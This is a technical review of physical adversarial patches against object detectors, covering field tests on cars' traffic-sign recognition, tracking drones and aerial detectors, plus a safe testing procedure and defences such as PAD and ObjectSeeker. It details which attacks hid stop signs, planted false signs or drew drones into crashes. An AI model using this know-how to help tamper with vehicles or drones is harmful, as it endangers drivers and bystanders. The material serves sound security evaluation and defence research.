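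The advantage of the new patches over the older one is uncertain. In digital tests, AP was 92.2 with noise, 25.0 with the older patch, and 22.2 and 16.3 with the new ones. A version of the older patch made without the printability term lowered AP only to 44.6. Removing a constraint shouldn't weaken a digital attack, so that 20-point difference probably reflects variation between optimisation runs, which could also explain the smaller differences. The two new patches were also chosen from a sweep of up to 216 combinations of settings, which may have inflated their advantage.

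Unlike paper, a screen also produces its own light, so its colours stay bright in a dim room but may fade in direct sun. The protocol suits comparisons between patches, but the tester should print the strongest one before drawing conclusions about an attacker who uses a printed poster.

### Overhead imagery in the desert and on a tabletop

Hartnett and colleagues took printed patches to a property in the California desert and hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around the property. They recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), some with patches in view and some without. The patches were up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, and the crew fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route.

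They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO, and the other three were trained further on overhead images. The patches were made with Lee and Kolter's method, which is designed to make the detector's whole output wrong and typically produces false boxes on the patch. The table shows digital results for two of the models with patches 320 pixels wide. COWC contains aerial photographs of cars, and OATML contains drone images of a military vehicle. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and recall is averaged over several IoU thresholds, as in COCO.

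| Patch | COWC model, mAP | COWC model, recall | OATML model, mAP | OATML model, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Random starting pattern | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Optimised pattern | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The patch hid almost every vehicle from the COWC model. The OATML model's mAP also fell nearly to zero, but its recall hardly changed. It still found the vehicles but added many false boxes, so the fall in mAP does not show that the patch hid them.

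The team found no outdoor frame in which a patch worked as intended, so they checked their own work for mistakes. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false boxes, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The attack therefore failed somewhere between the printed patch and the distant camera.

Scale is the most likely reason. A 160-pixel patch for satellite images with 30 cm pixels would be 48 metres wide on the ground, 40 times the width of the largest print, which was 1.2 metres. If the drone's camera looked straight down with a 75° field of view, that print would be about 12 pixels wide in the video. The team had optimised one patch over random changes of size, from half to double, but this did not improve it. Shrinking a patch from 160 pixels to 12 reduces it to 8% of its width, far outside that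 range. They had optimised the other patches without any random changes.

The trial is good evidence that these patches fail at this scale, but it doesn't justify the broader conclusion that patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors. Even if all 22 sequences had contained a patch and counted as independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 13% per sequence.

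In the same year, Lian and colleagues reached a conclusion much more favourable to the attacker. They varied size, rotation and lighting during optimisation and scaled each patch to its aircraft. In one physical test, they photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in an existing aerial image. In another, they placed patches on model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. Many of the targets disappeared from the detector's output.

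A 15 cm model at 1 metre fills as much of the picture as a 15-metre aircraft at 100 metres, so a scaled test can reproduce pixel counts cheaply. But the scaled test leaves out haze, vibration and long-range optics. Lian and colleagues also published these results as example images, with no overall success rate and no control patches, so the results show that a printed patch can work on a model aircraft but not how often it does.

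### The transfer claims of April 2026

Two papers from April 2026 claim that patches can work on unfamiliar detectors and in physical scenes. Zhu and colleagues optimise one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting each model's influence as they go. They also blank out random parts of the patch so that its effect doesn't depend on any one area.

Their digital results suggest moderate transfer between detectors. They tried every pair of three detectors, each time holding out the third as an unseen target. The table shows the held-out detector's mAP on COCO images.

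| Unfamiliar detector | White control | Patch from the other two detectors | Extra loss from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | 28.2 | 25.6 |
| SSD | 52.1 | 32.1 | 20.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6 | 33.9 | 11.7 |

Using two models helped less than these numbers suggest. AdvPatch, an earlier method optimised on YOLOv5 alone, had already lowered SSD's score to 37.5, and the new patch lowered it by only about 5 points more. On PASCAL VOC images the difference was only 2.5 points.

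For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues photographed printed patches on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. They report consistently high success but publish only example pictures, without measured rates, distances or control patches, which isn't enough to establish that transfer is reliable.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present TriPatch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. The method attacks three parts of the detection process at once by lowering confidence scores, moving boxes away from the person and disrupting non-maximum suppression. A fourth term keeps the patch's brightness and colours within a moderate range. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks across several detectors.

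Attacking both boxes and scores is plausible, since a detector may keep a usable box if only one changes. The suppression term is harder to justify because it penalises overlap between confident boxes. Yan and colleagues say this helps non-maximum suppression remove them, but boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive. The term also penalises high confidence, which may be why it helps. A test of this method should include a detector without non-maximum suppression, such as YOLO26 with its default head.

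Bagley and colleagues, by contrast, found poor physical transfer. In digital tests, their patches for YOLOv2 also disturbed other models, though less strongly. The better of the two patches lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 68.9, compared with 94.5 for noise, and YOLOv5x's to 77.8, compared with 88.4. They write that transfer in the laboratory was "not good enough to be reported". Publishing the numbers would have been more useful, because negative results are scarce and help show how far a patch can transfer.

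### Why the physical results disagree

| Physical test | Distance | Patch | Lighting | Model | Control patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang | Under 1 m to over 3 m | Printed | Not studied | ViT classifier, white-box | None | 45% of images |
| Bagley and colleagues | 2–9 m | On a screen | Controlled | YOLOv2, white-box | Black and noise | Lower average scores, with erratic variation |
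| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m | Printed, up to 1.2 m wide | Bright sun | Four Faster R-CNN models | None | No working frame |
| Lian and colleagues | Scaled down | Printed, on model aircraft | Not stated | Aerial detectors | None | Example images |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not stated | Printed | Indoors and outdoors | Not stated | None | Example images |

Distance and patch size explain much of the disagreement, because they determine how many pixels the patch covers. With the roadside camera of the earlier examples, a patch 40 cm wide is 400 pixels wide in the image at 2 metres, 89 at 9 metres and 16 at 50 metres. Results at laboratory distances would therefore be a poor guide to results across that camera's working range. In Yuan and Zhang's head-on photographs, success fell from 61% at 1–3 metres to 25% beyond 3 metres.

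The choice of detector also favours the attacker in some tests. In Lian and colleagues' digital comparison, the white-box patch left YOLOv2 with an AP of 6.3 and YOLOv5x with 73.9. A laboratory result for YOLOv2 is therefore a poor estimate of a newer model's robustness. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR are the most recent detectors in these tests, but Yuan and Zhang attacked them only in rendered scenes.

It is still unclear how much lighting contributed. The desert sun caused glare and the Jeep raised dust, but the patches were also tiny in the video. A trial could separate the loss due to size from the loss due to light by photographing the same printed patch and controls at several distances from 2 to 50 metres, once in shade and once in sun.

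### How resolution, blur and compression weaken a patch

Resizing and blur remove a patch's fine detail before the image reaches the detector. In a digital example, Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack. Shrinking the background while leaving the patch unchanged did too, which suggests that the attack depended on the patch's size relative to the scene as well as on its detail. They tried several resizing methods and reported results for the one that weakened the patch least.

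Bagley and colleagues' patches worked poorly with fewer than about 1,000 areas of uniform colour, and adding more brought no further improvement. If 1,000 areas formed a square grid, there would be about 32 on each side, so the camera would need at least 32 pixels across the patch to distinguish them. In the roadside camera's image, a 40 cm patch falls to 32 pixels across at 25 metres, or at about 8 metres after the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels. This is only a rough estimate of the detail an attack needs, because the areas are irregular and other detectors may respond to coarser patterns.

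Making the patch coarser from the start doesn't reliably strengthen the attack. Lian and colleagues compared patches of 50 × 50 and 150 × 150 pixels and concluded that resolution usually matters little, but some of the differences they measured are large. With the patch optimised on YOLOv5n, YOLOv2's AP was 20.6 at the higher resolution and 63.9 at the lower one. With the patch optimised on the Swin Transformer and tested on the same model, the lower resolution worked better, giving an AP of 73.6 instead of 86.5. Each patch came from a separate optimisation, so chance may account for part of these differences.

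None of these studies measured how much compression alone weakens a finished patch. Yuan and Zhang optimised some patches to withstand JPEG compression, blur and noise, but patches optimised only for those effects almost never worked from other viewpoints. Compression should still weaken fine patterns, and narrow areas that differ only in colour should blur first.

A tester can measure this without another trial by encoding the original recordings at several settings. The comparison has to include the control patch, because compression makes people harder to detect even without the adversarial pattern. Suppose that at CRF 22 the detector misses 70% of people with the patch and 20% with the control, and that at CRF 42 it misses 75% and 45%. The attack appears slightly stronger at CRF 42, but the pattern's own contribution has fallen from 50 percentage points to 30.

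## Testing patches on finished products

A patch that fools a detector in most frames may not affect the product that uses the detector. Other parts of the product can be unaffected by a missed detection, compensate for it or, in some designs, make its consequences worse. Testers therefore have to judge a patch's success by what the finished product displays or does.

### From a missed object to an accident

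A tracker, a map or an attentive driver can make up for a missed sign, and radar may still measure the distance to the car ahead. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could fail to change the vehicle's behaviour when the test included tracking, planning and control.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated several of these safeguards with OpenPilot, software that can steer and control the speed of more than 300 car models. They added emergency braking, a collision warning, a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, and a check that blocks acceleration or braking commands outside a safe range. They altered the network's output by amounts that earlier patch attacks had caused,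 rather than showing patches to the camera. The results therefore describe what happens after a patch has worked and don't measure how often patches succeed.

The emergency braking depends on this ratio:

time to collision = distance to the car ahead ÷ closing speed

In Chen and colleagues' design, braking begins when the time to collision in seconds falls below the car's own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. A car travelling at 50 mph behind one travelling at 30 mph closes the gap at 8.9 metres per second, so braking begins at 5.9 seconds, or about 53 metres. If a patch makes the car ahead seem 15 metres further away, a braking system that uses the same camera data starts braking at a true distance of 38 metres, while one with its own radar still starts at 53 metres.

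Chen and colleagues therefore found that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking. Some cars use the same camera data for emergency braking and driver assistance, and others turn emergency braking off while driver assistance is active. Attacks on steering were harder to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more of the resulting accidents.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

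In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the traffic sign recognition systems of four production cars. These systems use a camera behind the windscreen to find signs and show them to the driver. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs by attaching printed stickers. They chose three attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar detectors in physical tests. The attacks came from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). No code had been released for any of them, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. They optimised each one on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN because they had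 no access to the cars' own models.

One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. The team tested six patterns on each of these five recognition functions, giving 30 combinations, and drove past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign it supported.

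| Car | Patterns that hid the stop sign | Patterns that hid the speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported |
| Car 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 |

Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three passes. One was the 2018 attack optimised on Faster R-CNN, and the other was the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* optimised on YOLOv5. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar detectors.

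Three passes are too few to establish a success rate of 100% or 0%. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from 29% to 100% for three successes in three passes, and from 0% to 71% for no successes. Wang and colleagues write that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never vary, but an exact binomial interval doesn't require variation. The overall rate also depends on which cars and attacks the team chose, so it is not the probability that a patch will fool a randomly chosen car.

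### Spatial memorisation

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars stored signs by location. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every trial, even after a minute. Object trackers typically keep a lost object for at most three seconds.

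The team calls this *spatial memorisation*. The car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, however long that takes. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car can store the sign after one clear view of about a second, or perhaps less. For the same reason, a patch that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once.

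However, memorisation can't explain every failed attack. None of the six patterns hid the stop sign from Car 1, even though it never stored a sign in these trials. The only car that any pattern fooled was Car 2, which did store signs.

### Success measures for the whole system

Wang and colleagues turned this behaviour into two measures, one for hiding a sign (SysHA) and one for inventing a sign (SysAA). They divide the approach to the sign into n stretches of road and measure the per-frame attack success in each:

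SysHA = Π hᵢ^(d ÷ (n × v × t))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(d ÷ (n × v × t))

Here hᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the patch hides the sign, and aᵢ is the share in which a patch produces a false sign. The detector normally first detects the sign at distance d, the car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. The car therefore has d ÷ (v × t) opportunities to store the sign, and the exponent is the equal share of these that falls in each of the n stretches.

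The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* shows how much the result can change. Wang and colleagues measured its success outdoors against the detector it was made for:

| Distance to the sign | 25–30 m | 20–25 m | 15–20 m | 10–15 m | 5–10 m | 0–5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the patch hid the sign | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 82.0% | 56.6% | 84.6% |

The average is 87.1%, which looks like a strong attack. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to store a sign. It then has one opportunity in each 5-metre stretch, so the exponent is 1 and the chance of hiding the sign is the product of the six values:

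1.00 × 1.00 × 0.992 × 0.820 × 0.566 × 0.846 = 0.39

An attack that works in 87% of frames therefore hides the sign on only 39% of approaches. The attack's weakness between 5 and 10 metres alone lowers that share by almost half.

Under the same rule, making the car store a false sign is much easier than hiding a real one. If a patch produces a false sign in 20% of frames in each of the six stretches, the car has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of storing it at least once. A hiding attack with the same 20% success rate in each stretch would work on fewer than one approach in 10,000.

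The table shows the average results for the three hiding attacks. The "unfamiliar detectors" are six models that the team hadn't used to make the patches.

| Hiding attack | Known detector, per frame | Known detector, SysHA | Unfamiliar detectors, per frame | Unfamiliar detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
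| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When the detector was known, the inventing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but its SysAA was 87.6%, about twice the hiding attack's SysHA. Against unfamiliar detectors, its SysAA was 64.2%.

The measures are useful for ranking attacks, but the percentages are rough. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the storage time t, though it was no more than one second in the cars that stored signs. In the 39% example, the result would fall to 15% if t were a quarter of a second and rise to 62% if it were one second. Wang and colleagues averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The formulas also treat the opportunities as independent, which is as doubtful here as in the earlier multi-frame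 calculation. If a patch tends to work throughout one approach and fail throughout another, SysHA is too low and SysAA is too high.

The team drove at 5 mph for safety, which made the signs harder to hide. According to their formula, a car at that speed has six times as many opportunities to store a sign as one travelling at 30 mph. Some patterns that failed in the test might therefore hide a sign at normal road speed.

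### Earlier tests on real cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried to make a car misread speed limits rather than miss them. The team, from the car-electronics company Harman, designed signs with grey patterns that could pass for wear or sun damage. They had no access to the car's recognition model, so they first tested about 1,500 candidates by displaying them on a television. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at angles of up to 45°, then ran the images through a classifier they hadn't used to make the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean sign correctly. The team printed a selection of these at full size.

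They placed the printed adversarial signs and ordinary ones around a closed track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. They read the system's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40% of the adversarial signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

That 40% isn't comparable with the 6.67% in the four-car test, because Morgulis and colleagues printed only signs that had passed the screening. They also defined success differently. If the car displayed nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues would have counted it as a success. Some signs unexpectedly froze the recognition system for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted those as successes. The result shows that a printed pattern can repeatedly mislead a commercial product at ordinary speeds, but it comes from one car with software from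 2019 or earlier.

Jia and colleagues also used a single car, an unnamed 2021 model. They altered a 40 speed limit sign in two ways, to hide it or to make the car misread it, and in both cases the car didn't display the correct limit. According to Wang and colleagues, the team tried each attack only once. The rebuilt version of the hiding attack failed on all 30 passes in the four-car test, although its success rate on the academic detector was 98.7%, close to the original's 98.8%. The cars and signs were different, so the later failure doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, but it does show that one success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

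### Invented signs and tracking drones

A newer test is consistent with the prediction that inventing signs is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that resemble street art or advertising but detectors mistake for traffic signs. They tested cars from two leading brands with a false 5 km/h limit and a false "Children Crossing" sign, making ten passes per scenario. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

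The road test took place on a sunny afternoon, so this result doesn't cover darkness. In separate tests of a detector, the false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night. Ma and colleagues expect spatial memorisation to raise this to complete success in a car, but they didn't test the cars at night. The road test also had no control picture, such as a plain red ring, to show how readily these cars classify any round red shape as a sign.

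Making a car display a false sign is also easier than making it brake for one. In ten simulated drives, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop every time, while earlier attacks never did. The detector recognised the earlier patterns only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. Under SysAA, such a late detection would still count as a success.

In some products, the control system makes the error worse. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked camera drones that follow a person. The drone's tracker finds one chosen target in each frame and marks it with a box. The drone keeps its distance by keeping that box the same size. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away.

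The team flew each of three consumer drones ten times. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away, and the other two followed at about 2 metres.

| Drone | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) | Came within 6 m | Crashed or came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

A result of 60% from ten flights has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. Only one of the printed patterns fooled the drones. It contained a human-like shape, and Xie and colleagues had optimised it on a transformer tracker. The others failed, which suggests that opening an umbrella wasn't enough by itself, although flights with a plain umbrella would have been a better control.

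### What a product test can't show

A result on a finished product applies to one version of its software. A car's model name and year don't identify that version, and the manufacturer may change it the following week, perhaps because of the test. An update may stop a patch from working, or make a previously ineffective patch work if the new version has a different detector.

The number of vehicles is also small. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But they count all the sales of five brands, although they tested cars from only four. Counting only four brands would lower the share to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand they didn't test. Both estimates also assume that all of a brand's models use the same system and behave like the one tested.

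It is also hard to tell why an attack on a closed product failed. The detector may have recognised the sign despite the patch, or the car may have stored it during one clear view. The four-car test used temporary signs that aren't on any map, which ruled out map data as an explanation but also meant the test couldn't measure how much a map would help on a public road. All the tests on real cars checked only how the car reported signs, so none showed a car driving through a junction because it had missed a stop sign.

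### Running a test safely

The published tests suggest a workable procedure:

1. **Get permission.** The owners of the site and the vehicle should agree in writing, and a drone test also has to comply with aviation rules.
2. **Use a closed site.** Wang and colleagues used the empty roof of a car park, kept to its 5 mph limit and made sure that nobody could see the altered signs from a public road. A proper test track, like the one in the Negev, allows realistic speeds.
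3. **Keep people out of danger.** A trained driver should control the car while someone else watches the display. For their self-built drone, Xie and colleagues carried the aircraft by hand and moved it as the software would have done.
4. **Record the product's state.** The record should include the software version, settings, weather and light level. Wang and colleagues kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.
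5. **Clear stored signs between passes.** Otherwise, a clean sign from one pass could spoil the next hiding test at the same spot. Ma and colleagues drove the car away after each pass and checked that its memory had cleared.
6. **Screen first, then repeat.** Three passes with each of 14 signs took Wang and colleagues more than two hours per car. A tester could use three passes to find promising patterns, then repeat those and the controls at least 30 times in random order over several days.
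7. **Remove every patch afterwards.** A forgotten sign could mislead a passing car.
8. **Tell the manufacturer before publishing.** The report should include the recordings, the software version and enough detail to reproduce the failure, and the two sides should agree on a publication date.

Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars, including those that no patch had fooled. Under their agreement with the companies, they published a list of five possible models without saying which four they had tested or which one was Car 2. Ma and colleagues hid anything in their photographs that could identify the brands, whereas Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers and then named the drones. Anonymity protects drivers while a fault remains unfixed, but it also prevents owners and other researchers from checking whether an update has fixed it. A sensible compromise is to withhold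 the name until the manufacturer has had time to respond, then publish it with the software version and repeat the test on the updated product.

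## Testing defences against patches

If a patch defeats a product in testing, the developer can add a defence. Some defences alter the image before detection, some retrain the detector, and some run it many times on partly covered images and combine the results. Any of them can also make the detector perform worse on ordinary images, which are nearly all the images it receives, so testers have to measure that decline as carefully as the protection.

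### Smoothing busy regions

Many early patches looked like dense noise, with sharp changes from pixel to pixel. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this to suppress them. Their method calculates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and scales the result, g, from 0 to 1 across the image. It then selects blocks of 15 × 15 pixels whose average g exceeds 0.1, and within them replaces each pixel value x with

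x × (1 − λ × g)

The bracket can't fall below zero. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with a g above 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, the method darkens sharp edges rather than blurring them.

Naseer and colleagues tested their defence on an image classifier, not an object detector. A patch covering 2% of the picture cut accuracy to 11.0%, and the defence restored it to 70.9%. On clean images, the defence reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1%. JPEG compression at quality 30 reduced accuracy on clean images by a similar amount but restored accuracy on patched images to only 45.0%.

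This treatment can fail against smoother patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it with YOLOv5s in *PAD*. It raised mAP from 51.1 to 91.6 against a small, noisy DPatch, but lowered mAP from 28.5 to 18.2 against one of the printable patches of Thys and colleagues, whose optimisation penalises sharp changes.

### Finding and removing the patch

PAD, the "Patch-Agnostic Defense" that Jing and colleagues propose, needs no training on example patches. It looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest:

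1. Measure how much each small window reveals about its four neighbours. A patch of sky predicts the sky beside it, but an adversarial pattern doesn't predict the coat around it.
2. Compress the image again as a JPEG at several qualities and measure how much each region changes. Regions with a different compression history change by different amounts.
3. Average the two maps and keep the highest fifth of the values.
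4. Delete small isolated spots.
5. Outline every region in the picture with the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network, and fill with black each region that lies at least half inside the remaining area.

(The published formula for step 1 needs checking before reuse. It gives the highest values to windows that share the most information with their neighbours, which is the opposite of the description.)

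PAD raised YOLOv5s's mAP from 28.5 to 84.0 against the printable patch that defeated smoothing, but only from 36.0 to 42.0 against one natural-looking patch. On clean images, mAP changed by at most half a point for the three detectors in the main comparison. Step 3 keeps a fifth of every image, whether or not it contains a patch, so these clean results depend on steps 4 and 5 to discard the harmless regions.

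A printed patch should be harder for PAD to find than a pasted one because it passes through the same lens, sensor and codec as its surroundings, which leaves step 2 less to detect. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that PAD cut the success rate of printed patches in the APRICOT dataset to 2.27%. Those patches were designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there, and the success rate counts only these false detections, so a defence that blacked out the whole picture would score 0%.

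NAPGuard is a second detector trained to find patches, including natural-looking ones. It works well on images like its training data. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its AP50 for locating patches was 99.5 on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs, but only 43 to 58 on four other datasets. It often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch altogether. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of detecting small objects, which affects NAPGuard as well as the detector it protects, because a patch on a distant pedestrian is also a small object.

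### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the image alone and changes the detector's weights θ. In the notation used earlier for making a patch, it looks for

min over θ of E[max over P of loss(θ, A(P, x, t))]

The inner step finds the patch P that causes the largest error in the current detector. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the detector finds the objects despite the patch. Training alternates between the two steps and is slow because every update needs a new attack. It can also become unstable, and it may lower clean accuracy. *ARMOR*, a paper from August 2026, cites one such method whose detector lost 36% of its clean mAP.

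In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for a less demanding substitute for adversarial training that would suit aerial cameras, whose operators may have only a few hundred labelled images. Their method places patches on the cars during training, but the patches are random pixels, so this isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. The method first fine-tunes the detector in the ordinary way, then trains it on images with everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out, and finally trains it on a mixture of blacked-out and normal images.

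YOLOv3 was trained on 780 images of a side street and tested on 63 more. The table shows its average confidence for the cars, on a scale of 0 to 1. The last two columns are for patches optimised against the defended model.

| Training | No patch | Patch for the original model | Patch for the defended model | AP with that patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
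| The same, with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With blacked-out backgrounds too | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Blacking out the backgrounds helped most against the patch, but on its own it produced many false detections because the model learned to treat any region that wasn't black as a car. The third phase corrected this.

ARMOR's benefit almost disappears when measured by AP. The ordinary fine-tuned model had an average confidence of 0.14 under attack, far below a threshold of 0.5, but its AP was 0.95. It still ranked nearly all the cars above its false boxes, so a lower threshold might have recovered many of them without new training. Comparing the models at equal numbers of false detections would show how much ARMOR adds.

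With printed patches on car roofs, average confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for the fine-tuned model. In a motion-blur test with three toy cars, ARMOR did better than the fine-tuned model with the patch (0.59 compared with 0.23) but worse without it (0.65 compared with 0.95). The strongest of several attacks designed to defeat ARMOR lowered its confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. The main test covers only one class and one camera, and its 63 images come from the same video feed as the training images. Wang and colleagues also tried true adversarial fine-tuning and found it highly unstable, but they give no numbers.

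### Certified detection, step by step

All the defences so far may fail against a pattern nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible pattern within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* provides one for hiding attacks, using an ordinary detector:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side and run the detector, then do the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked images.
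3. Run the detector on the full image. Delete any box from a masked image if a full-image box of the same class covers more than 60% of it, since it is probably a duplicate.
4. Group the remaining masked-image boxes that overlap heavily and replace each group with one box that covers them all.
5. Return the full-image boxes together with the merged ones.

Wherever the patch is, some of the masks hide all of it. The patch can't affect the detector in those images, so the detector can find the object if enough of it remains visible.

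An attacker could still use the full image to create a false box that deletes a correct one in step 3, but the 60% rule limits the damage. Suppose a masked-image box covers 1,000 pixels, 700 of them on a pedestrian and 300 beside them. A box that deletes it must cover more than 600 of those pixels. At most 300 of these can be beside the pedestrian, so more than 300 must be on the pedestrian. The output therefore still contains a box that covers part of the pedestrian.

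### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to one labelled object in one image. It guarantees that ObjectSeeker will return a box of the right class that overlaps the object, whatever the pattern on a single patch of the stated size and shape, at any of the stated positions. Certified recall is the share of objects in a test set that have this guarantee.

The main results use a square patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows certified recall at the confidence threshold that gives a clean recall of 80% on PASCAL VOC and 60% on COCO. Swin is a Mask R-CNN with a Swin-S backbone. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object.

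| Position of the patch | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| Over it | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

As the patch grows to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changes if the patch doesn't touch the object, but falls steadily if it does. A patch carried on a person's body belongs in the bottom row, where the guarantee is weakest.

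The guarantee has other limits. By default, a predicted box counts if it overlaps the object at all, even if it touches only one corner of a pedestrian or surrounds the entire picture. A stricter variant requires an IoU of 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. The proof doesn't cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there, and the standard set of masks doesn't cover two patches. In a trial with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 5.1% for patches over the object, and this figure came from checking only a small sample of the possible positions. The certificate is conservative in one respect, because it also covers colours that no printer could produce.

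Certifying against a 1% patch would be meaningless for distant pedestrians in the roadside camera's image, because the patch would measure 144 × 144 pixels and could completely cover a pedestrian 68 pixels tall and 20 wide. The tester should instead certify against a patch an attacker could carry, such as one 40 cm wide, which would be 16 pixels wide at 50 metres. At that size, the vertical lines would still be 62 pixels apart, so most pedestrians at that distance would stand between two of them. For them, only a horizontal line could separate the patch from part of the body, leaving at most about 26 pixels of head and shoulders or of legs. Certified recall therefore depends on how well the detector handles occlusion.

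With YOLOR, clean AP50 fell only from 94.3 to 92.9 on VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO. The larger drawback is that the system runs the detector 121 times per image. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, it took 40 milliseconds per VOC image. A cheap camera could not match that speed.

### Eleven defences on the same patches

Developers of defences usually choose their own attacks and settings, which makes published scores hard to compare. In August 2025, Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, from YOLOv2 to Deformable DETR, to make 94 types of patch. They pasted these into photographs from INRIA and COCO to produce APDE, a dataset of 94,000 images.

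The table ranks the nine defences without certificates by their AP50 for people under hiding attacks, averaged over all the detectors. The last column gives each defence's lowest score with any detector.

| Defence | How it works | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model of clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Finds and removes regions | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
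| Local gradients smoothing | Darkens busy regions | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | Detector trained to recognise patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
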